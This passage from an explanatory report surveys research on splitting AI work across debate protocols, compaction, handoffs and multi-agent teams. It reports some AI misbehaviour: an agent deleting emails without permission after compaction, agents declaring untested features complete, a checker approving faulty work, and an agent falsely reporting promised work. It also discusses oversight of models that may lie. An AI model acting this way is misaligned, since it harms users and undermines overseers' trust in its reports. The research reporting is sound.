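2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together they imply *F*, so they can't both be true. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. So exactly one claim is false, but finding it requires settling *A*. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who could settle individual claims and checked 100 of them at random would find the false one less than 10% of the time.

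The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. That doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. A better note at the boundary wouldn't help either, since nobody has the information it would need to contain.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to check by sampling, or robust enough that overturning it would take many flaws. They believed many important decisions don't rest on either kind. The problem also affects Christiano's amplification plan, because a tree of subquestions may include some that the model can't answer.

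### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is to stop requiring the opponent to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, one model is the prover and the other is the estimator:

1. The prover divides a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
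4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points if the estimator erred in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it erred in the other direction. The earlier rounds compare the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the parts of that claim. Only the last round uses a human judgment.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. In a simplified version with one round, the prover picks a subclaim at random and challenges its probability as too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero, even though the estimator has not found the false subclaim.

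An honest prover faces the opposite difficulty. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator claims that the conclusion is false and that some unknown subclaim must be wrong. It can again give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so the prover gains very little by exposing an error. With 1,000 subclaims, each error could be as small as 0.001.

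The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, *ρ*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*.

One example is the question of whether most studies support a drug. If two thirds do, changing the answer would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies. This gives a *ρ* of 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100. In the worst case, a 1% chance of error in each step makes it certain that one step is wrong.

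In an argument with *d* levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and one in 100 million for the proof. Training would struggle to detect a difference of one in 100 million. Without stability, a dishonest prover still can't expect to do well by lying, but an honest one may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of failure. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem caused by the definition of stability.

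The theorem guarantees that a suitable estimator exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, which aren't available. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is more than a billion.

Researchers don't yet know how many useful arguments are stable. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and ten studies that share one faulty dataset are not independent. Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that led her to describe the problem, and that it rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step. Brown-Cohen and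 colleagues suggest using a mechanical proof checker for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

### First experiments

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. Neither role improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support. In one sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had the original passage.

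Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what the models learn in training. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the limits of the models, which had one to eight billion parameters. The debates were also shallow, and none tested deliberately obfuscated arguments. The result shows that small models may fail to divide a claim sensibly long before obfuscation becomes the main problem.

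*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses isolation differently, to check a model that may be lying. The checker saves the model's state, asks it a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because after the reset it has no record of the first question. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere the reset doesn't reach.

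The method is for large computations that rely on many answers from an outside source, such as human judgments. It doesn't need an honest debater, but the result must stay the same even if a small share of those answers is wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in up to 5% of the answers, it can be false only when more than 5% are wrong, and 60 random checks would then miss all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time. The model must also prove that its result follows from the answers it gave.

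Guan, Kalai and colleagues tried this on computations that used a program for recognising handwritten digits as the outside source. The checker typically consulted the program about 76 times, while doing the largest computation directly would have meant consulting it 67 million times. Checking was faster only when direct computation needed more than about seven million consultations. The guarantee doesn't cover a computation in which a single wrong answer can change the result.

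## Dividing an agent's work into successive subgoals

When an agent builds a program over several days, each stage starts from what the previous stage left behind, so developers run long jobs like this as a chain of subgoals. A worker can look up when a band formed without knowing why anyone wants the date, but these stages can't be isolated like that. When its context window fills up, the agent either starts a new session from files and notes or continues from a compressed version of its history.

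Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long-running agent's work to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. According to a 2026 Anthropic post, one agent in the 2025 system turned the specification into a task list, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session. A summary of the 2025 post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the failures Anthropic saw. Some agents tried to build too much at once and ran out of context with the code half-written. Others saw that some features existed and declared the whole project finished, or marked features complete without testing them end to end.

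The alternative to a new session is *compaction*, in which a model summarises the history and the agent carries on from the summary.

### What survives compaction

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction harms an agent's work in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent tried to finish the task. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had taken, so this limit may have caused some of the failures.

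The harm depended on where the agent's progress was stored. These are the success rates for web searches and coding tasks, in percent:

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, current files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

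A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so a later cut puts more of them at risk. A coding agent's finished work stays in the files, and a later cut did less harm in that setting. The summary at the first cut added nothing to what the files already provided. A search agent could get some of the same protection by saving its findings to a file as it works.

### Rules that disappear

Files rarely record how the user wants the work done. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the instructions for summarising included a request for constraints that should persist.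 Once a summary had omitted a rule, nothing later in the history restored it.

Test scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 didn't reveal this loss, because they barely changed when compaction happened more often. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from the code what it was building, but not that the user wanted one folder left untouched.

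In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without permission afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Repeating that instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails.

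In a wider set of tests by Wang and colleagues, the summarisers kept 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues examined. Wang and colleagues used mostly small models and inserted the instructions into long, unrelated conversations, which may account for much of the difference. When a separate program extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived. This is the same remedy as copying the definition of Peak Season into every chunk of the Finch contract that needs it.

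### Notes written from notes

What an agent learns while working is harder to pass on than a rule the user put into words at the start, because the agent may not yet know which observations matter. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules were hidden. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents that received them nearly always did well. Without them, an agent had to work out the rules over eight lives, each with a different starting layout.

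The experiment compared a single agent playing all eight lives with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, a chain had got about as far as a single agent had after two and a half to four.

Liu then varied what passed between the agents. These are the scores out of 5 for GPT-6.1 Sol in the later lives, on the ten games where it lost most in the chain:

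| What each new agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because one agent played every life | 4.24 |

Changing agents did no harm. The length limit caused some of the loss, but most of it came from writing each note from the previous one, much as facts disappear when a model keeps revising a book summary. An observation that would explain a rule may look unimportant until several lives later, and by then no note mentions it. The loss was smaller over all 56 games. The chain scored 3.77, or 4.16 when the writers could read the full record, compared with 4.41 for the single agent.

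Asking for a differently organised note hardly helped. Liu recommends storing the full history outside the context window and writing each new summary from it. This requires storage but takes no extra room in the next agent's context.

### Repeating work and stopping early

An agent that doesn't know what its predecessor did has to find out. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks. Each successor got the same files, either alone or with a record of the earlier work. The table gives the median number of actions and tool results the successor needed, with the share of tasks solved in brackets:

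| Successor | Files only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 (46.4%) | 41 (52.5%) | 53 (51.4%) | 55 (50.8%) |
| Gemma | 49 (42.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 33 (44.2%) | 39 (43.6%) |
| Devstral | 175 (34.3%) | 73 (49.2%) | 123 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

The records saved successors a lot of work but had less effect on whether they solved the task. At 61 of the 181 points, the code was already correct, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Successors given only the files had to do the most work when the first agent had just changed the code in response to a failed test, because the files couldn't show which test had failed or why the code had changed.

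Restarting a task is sometimes better than handing it over unfinished. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested web searches in which a cheaper model passed the full history of its unfinished search to a stronger one. This recovered about 96% of the stronger model's quality but cost more than discarding the search and starting again with the stronger model, which recovered all of it.

Missing information and false certainty tend to cause different failures. In the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had omitted something essential. Summaries presented a guess as settled more often in runs that stopped early (57%) than in runs that used up their actions (46%). A handoff note should therefore record each finding and whether someone has confirmed it.

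Agents can also stop early for reasons unrelated to the notes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic used new sessions instead. The next model, Opus 4.5, largely didn't have this problem, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction.

### The near door and the far door

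Even with complete notes, a worker can reach its subgoal in a way that makes the next one harder. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a goal elsewhere in the building. The near door is 3 steps away and 10 steps from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the goal. If the subgoal is to leave the room as quickly as possible, the robot takes the near door and needs 13 steps instead of 9. It still completes each subtask in the fewest steps possible from where that subtask starts.

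Thomas Dietterich discusses a similar maze in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. MAXQ is a method for learning a task that a programmer has divided into subtasks. It aims for *recursive optimality*, which means doing each subtask as well as possible given how its own subtasks are done, without regard to what comes afterwards. The 13-step trip meets this standard. The stronger standard, *hierarchical optimality*, requires the best total result that the division allows, which here is the 9-step trip. Dietterich chose recursive optimality because it lets a program learn a subtask once and reuse it anywhere.

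One way to correct the robot's choice is to add a penalty for each exit, 10 for the near door and 4 for the far one. The totals are then 13 and 9, so even a robot whose only goal is to leave the room chooses the far door. But this requires knowing the right penalties. A program can start with guesses and revise them after solving the later subtask, but it then has to solve the divided problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the undivided one. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another option, which is to give the subtask the relevant details as inputs, such as the robot's destination. For a language-model agent, the input could be one sentence about what the next step needs.

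The definition of success can also be wrong. Suppose the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves that room. From most places a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make. The remedy here is to count only reaching the goal as success.

In robotics, a badly finished subtask can make the next one impossible. For example, a robot arm may pick up a mug by the handle when its next task is to hang the mug by that handle. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) trains a second program to distinguish the states where one skill ends from those where the next can start, and rewards the first skill for ending in states that look like good starting points for the next.

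Matching neighbouring skills may not be enough, because small deviations can build up until a later skill fails. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) therefore trains each skill to end in states from which all remaining subtasks are likely to succeed. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) instead adapts the later skill by training it from states where the earlier skill finished successfully.

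### Instructions that arrive in parts

Users sometimes create the boundaries by giving their instructions a bit at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) gives the example of Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will give three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

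Laban and Hayashi split 600 instructions in this way and simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received the parts one by one than when they received the original instruction. Listing the same parts in a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording did little harm. A model's best conversations were only 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst ones more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer.

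Repeating the instructions recovered only part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the single list and 59.1 when the parts came one by one. It scored 65.3 when each message repeated the earlier parts, and 76.6 when a final message repeated them all. That final message contained the same information as the single list, so the 14-point gap between them probably comes from the model's earlier answers, which were still in its context. Starting a new session with a complete list of requirements would remove those answers.

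Later work suggests that the problem persists but developers can reduce it. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did worse when given instructions in parts, though how much worse depended on the model and the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that at least one model kept nearly all of its performance when it also had a search system. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap by training models on their own behaviour with complete instructions.

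### Errors over a long chain

Suppose a job has 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and 19 handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time. If failures are independent and nobody checks anything, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.99^20 × 0.98^19 ≈ 0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 0.56

The handoffs reduce the chance of success more than the steps do. Grouping the work into five sessions of four steps would leave four handoffs and raise that chance to 75%, if the steps stay as reliable in longer sessions.

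Checks can achieve the same result without moving the boundaries. If a check after every step and handoff catches half of the failures, and the agent corrects every failure caught, the chance of success is again 75%. If the checks catch 90%, the chance rises to 94%. But a checker needs the information that the worker lacked. If it reads only the summary the email agent received, it can't detect that the deletions needed permission.

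In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues checked each move by voting, asking for it repeatedly until one answer was far enough ahead. If every step and handoff in the 20-step job needed a lead of two votes, the job would succeed about 99% of the time, for roughly twice the work. However, their system counted answers as the same only if they matched exactly. Two good handoff notes will almost never match word for word, so a system that votes on notes needs another way to decide whether they agree.

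The puzzle suits very small steps because its state can be written down exactly. Each call received only the positions of the disks, the general strategy and the previous move. Unlike the notes in Liu's games, this record passes from one call to the next without losing information.

Small steps also make voting affordable. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will get 1,000 in a row right only 0.004% of the time. Most attempts at a long piece would contain different mistakes, so they wouldn't agree. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a 95% chance of solving the puzzle would cost about twice as much with 100-move pieces as with single moves, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000-move pieces.

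Voting also requires that repeated attempts don't keep making the same mistake. In two test runs over 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that reached 750 tokens, because about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong.

A software project rarely has one exact answer to vote on, so Anthropic's 2026 system used a separate agent as the checker. Before each stage, the building agent and the checker agreed on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria. The checker then clicked through the running program as a user would. The checker needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it often found real faults and approved the program anyway.

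Anthropic compared this system with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 for both, on building a program for making video games. The single agent's program produced games that didn't respond to the controls, while the divided system's games were playable. The divided system cost more than 20 times as much. It also had a planning agent, so this comparison doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the stages and moved the checking to the end. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours on a program for recording and mixing music. In its second round of feedback, the checker still found that the record button didn't record any sound.

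## Dividing work among agents that run at the same time

In a chain, each agent can inspect the work of earlier agents. Agents that work at the same time can't, because the parts their work has to fit don't exist yet. Each agent makes small decisions about names, formats, styles and unusual cases, and the others often don't learn of them. The parts may then not fit together, even if each is correct by itself.

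### A date that two agents read differently

Suppose the cold store in the Finch contract wants a program to bill its customers. A pallet costs £9 a week, or £14 in Peak Season, which runs from 1 November to 15 January. One agent writes the part that records bookings while another writes the part that works out charges. Nobody tells them which date format to use, so the booking agent puts the day first and the charging agent expects the month first.

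| Test | Input | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking part alone | A booking for 3 November | "03/11/2026" | Yes |
| Charging part alone | "11/03/2026", ten pallets | £140 a week | Yes |
| Joined program | A booking for 3 November, ten pallets | £90 a week | No |

The charging part reads "03/11/2026" as 11 March and applies the ordinary price. The program runs normally and undercharges Finch by £50 a week. A booking for 25 November would cause a more obvious failure, because there is no 25th month. Neither agent could have found the mistake with its own tests, because each wrote its tests with the same assumption as its code.

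A similar mismatch occurred in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested pairs of coding agents. One agent changed the function edit_file so that it could edit several files at once, and renamed it edit_files. It mentioned this to its partner, but the partner kept writing code for the old version, which took a single filename. The combined program then received a list of filenames and looked for one file with the whole list as its name.

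### One continuous context or parallel search

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published advice that seemed to conflict. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing work among agents in a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. His example was a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One agent has to build the background and pipes, and another the bird. The first misunderstands its task and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird, and a third agent has to combine them.

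Yan drew two principles from this. The first, according to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, is to share full records of agents' actions, because a single message about a subtask leaves out earlier decisions. Sharing these records would help both agents understand which game they were copying, but they could still draw the bird and the background in clashing styles because neither can see what the other is drawing. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. He recommended using one agent with one continuous context, and compressing the context if it grows too long.

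Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* made the case for using several agents. A lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to research different parts of the question at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

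Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat. Its teams used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as one agent. On another test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more, and the comparison doesn't show how much a single agent would have gained from the same number of tokens.

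The two posts are mostly about different kinds of work, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that agents can read in parallel more easily than they can write. For example, an agent that looks up one company's board makes no decision that affects the search for another's. Even in Anthropic's research system, a single agent writes the final report. Anthropic also noted that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research does.

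Since then, each company has moved towards the other's position. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends starting with one agent. Some developers had spent months on elaborate systems, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well. Anthropic now says a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. It adds that the main benefit of parallel work is thoroughness, since a team often takes longer overall than a single agent.

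The guide recommends using several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material would fill up one agent's context, when parts of the task are independent, and when one agent would have too many tools to choose between. In the first situation, for example, a customer support agent can have another agent read a long order history and return only the order's status and date.

Cognition (2026) announced in April that the field had changed and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the new approach as keeping all writing in a single sequence while other agents give advice. For example, one agent reviews another's code, or a small, fast model consults a larger one on difficult points.

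Both companies therefore favour extra agents for gathering information and checking finished work, but advise against them for writing whose parts depend closely on each other. Anthropic is more willing to let agents write separate parts of a program at the same time, provided they first agree on how the parts will connect.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents, giving both the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The agents in a team therefore had to split the budget that a single agent had to itself. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team.

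There were four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In the others, a lead agent assigned and checked the work, the agents discussed it as equals, or the team had both a lead agent and discussion. These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
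| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

All the teams did much better than a single agent on financial analysis. One member could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations, and a lead agent could then combine their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less on the same budget.

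The Minecraft tasks have few independent parts. To make a wall, an agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the materials and a third craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and all the agents could already see the materials, so only the third had anything useful to do, and the team used the rest of its budget on messages.

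Web research improved by only three points, far less than in Anthropic's test. The equal budgets may explain part of the difference, but the models and questions were also different.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when the single agent was already good. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually made the results worse. This threshold is a rough guide, because the effect of the single agent's success rate is hard to separate from the effect of the type of task. The single agent was above the threshold on Minecraft planning, but that task also has to be done in order. It was above the threshold on the office tasks too, yet one kind of team still did slightly better. The software and command-line results are less certain because each combination had only 20 tasks.

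To help people choose an arrangement, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to measurements of the model, the task and the team. The formula identified the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores.

The paper reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, based on records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not a comparison of failure rates. Across all the tasks, separate agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, or about 1.2 times as often.

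### Two agents on one program

CooperBench tests the kind of work that Cognition warned about. For 12 open-source projects, Khatua and colleagues wrote features that could coexist but affected the same or related code. Each agent in a pair got one feature, couldn't see the other's assignment, and worked on its own copy of the program. The agents could message each other at any time. Afterwards, the system merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. In the undivided baseline, one agent wrote both features.

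These are the success rates on 652 tasks:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Dividing work looks worse on these tasks than it would in an average project, because Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to conflict. In 77% of the tasks, even the correct solutions conflicted when merged. The features were also small, averaging 52 changed lines, so one agent could easily hold both in its context. Two agents might do relatively better on features too large for one, but CooperBench doesn't test this.

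GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 28% of the tasks whether or not they could send each other messages. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, and after an ordinary merge, the success rate was 20% with messages and 14% without. But many of the remaining collisions were simple enough for other merging methods to repair, which removed the advantage.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, and much of what they wrote was repetitive, inaccurate or didn't answer the partner's question. The most useful messages came early and were specific. When an agent's first message contained a plan, the agents' changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% when it didn't.

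On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. A team of two has one pair of agents whose work can clash, a team of three has three such pairs, and a team of four has six.

The best team size depends on the work and on how "best" is measured. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one of Google's smaller models did best on web research with a team of seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

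### Boundary failures and weak models

A team of agents can fail because of how the work was divided, or because the model couldn't have done the work anyway. CooperBench's single-agent baseline gives a rough way to separate the two. GPT-5 failed 52% of the tasks when one agent did everything and 72% when a pair split the work. Dividing the work therefore added about 20 failures per 100 tasks, or a little over a quarter of the pairs' failures. The true share could be higher if pairs also solved some tasks that the single agent failed.

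Even the added failures partly reflect the model. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and sorted the causes:

- In 42%, an agent told its partner what it was doing, but the partner carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one never answered a question.

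Only the last group clearly fits the definition of a boundary failure, in which information is missing. In the first group, the information crossed the boundary, but the receiving agent didn't use it. In the second, the partner received a false report and couldn't check it, because it had no access to the other copy of the program. A better model might avoid many of these mistakes, and a single agent wouldn't have had to coordinate with anyone.

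In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures more broadly, identifying 14 types in records from seven systems for running teams of agents. In an early version, based on more than 200 records (the published version has more than 1,600), 42% of failures were specification problems, such as an agent ignoring its instructions. Another 37% arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored another's advice. The remaining 21% were failures to check the result properly.

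These groups describe what went wrong, but not whether one agent would have avoided it. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or skip a test. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the types (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) assume that the agents share a process. They don't arise in the same way between agents that each have a private context. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of how often dividing the work causes failure.

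The list is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types not on the list. It covered a wider range of problems, including those in building and maintaining the systems, whereas Cemri and colleagues make finer distinctions about how agents work together.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this in support of having several agents do the same step and compare answers. Comparing answers wouldn't catch the date problem in the billing program, because the agents would all lack the same information.

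CooperBench and the study by Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may coordinate better, which would fit Cognition's change of mind. They are also better at working alone, so by the 45% rule, a team would help on fewer tasks.

### Making the parts fit

The most direct remedy is to agree on the *interface*, the description of what passes between two parts, before anyone starts writing. For the billing program, this could be one line saying that dates are written year-month-day, as in 2026-11-03. Parnas's method of hiding each design decision inside one module makes interfaces shorter, because the agents have less to agree on. Anthropic's guide says that agents can build the visible part of a website and the part that runs on the server at the same time if the interface is clear. It warns against having different agents plan, code and test one feature, because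 they would have to keep explaining their decisions to one another. In one experiment with such roles, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

An interface has to cover what values mean as well as where they go. In one CooperBench task, two agents extended a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One added a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other added an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines to edit. The function was supposed to ignore capitalization by default. The second agent reported the opposite, and neither agent noticed the mistake. If a shared interface had stated the default, they could have checked their code against it.

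The second remedy is to give every file or decision one owner. Some successful pairs of agents in CooperBench did this by dividing a file at specific line numbers or by confirming with each other who would write what, but such agreements were rare. A decision that affects several files, such as the date format, also needs an owner, because dividing the files doesn't settle it.

Ownership helps only if the agents respect it. In another task, one agent was adding a rule for recognising identification codes and warned its partner not to add the same rule. The partner added one anyway but left out the curly brackets that the codes required, and the merged program kept the incorrect version. Software that rejects edits to another agent's files would prevent this more reliably than a warning.

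Third, the agents can share tests that run through both parts. For the billing program, one test would book ten pallets for 3 November and expect a charge of £140 a week. A test using 1 November would pass despite the fault, because the charging part would read the date as 11 January, which is also in Peak Season. Ideally, someone writes these tests from the interface before the agents start, so that they don't reflect either agent's assumptions.

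The fourth is to have one agent combine the parts and run the result. A lead agent seems to make teams less likely to overlook information. In the study by Kim and colleagues, single agents overlooked something they needed to remember in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a lead agent. When the other agents also talked directly to each other, coordination errors rose from 2% to 12%.

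The integrating agent can't treat a merge with no reported conflicts as proof that the program works, because merge software checks for overlapping edits. In one CooperBench task, an agent rewrote a section of code where its partner had added two functions. The merge reported no conflicts, but the functions were gone, and the program failed as soon as other code tried to load one of them.

A separate reviewer can find faults that the writer missed. According to gu-log, a blog that summarised Cognition's later post, the company's review agent starts with a clean context and finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. But review agents tend to stop too soon. Anthropic found that a reviewer may approve the work after one or two tests pass, so its guide recommends telling the reviewer to run every test and to try some inputs that the program should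 reject.

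## Testing for failures at the boundaries

Both halves of the cold store's billing program passed their own tests, because each agent wrote its tests with the same date format as its code. Checking the pieces of any divided task separately has the same weakness. Someone who compares a summary with its passage, or a function with its instructions, has only the information that the worker had. If that information was incomplete, the work will still look correct.

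Checking each part separately also skips most of the pairs of statements that could contradict each other. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for conflicting rules in 100 policy documents from a local government. The documents contained 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.54 million pairs. If every document had the same number of clauses, reading the documents one at a time would cover about 14,500 of those pairs, or less than 1%.

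### Four tests, in order

Someone who suspects a cut can test it in four steps:

1. Compare the divided system with the uncut baseline on tasks small enough to do whole.
2. Move the boundaries and run the system again.
3. Plant pairs of related facts at known distances, some in the same piece and some on opposite sides of a boundary.
4. Replace the workers' outputs with correct ones and rerun the merge.

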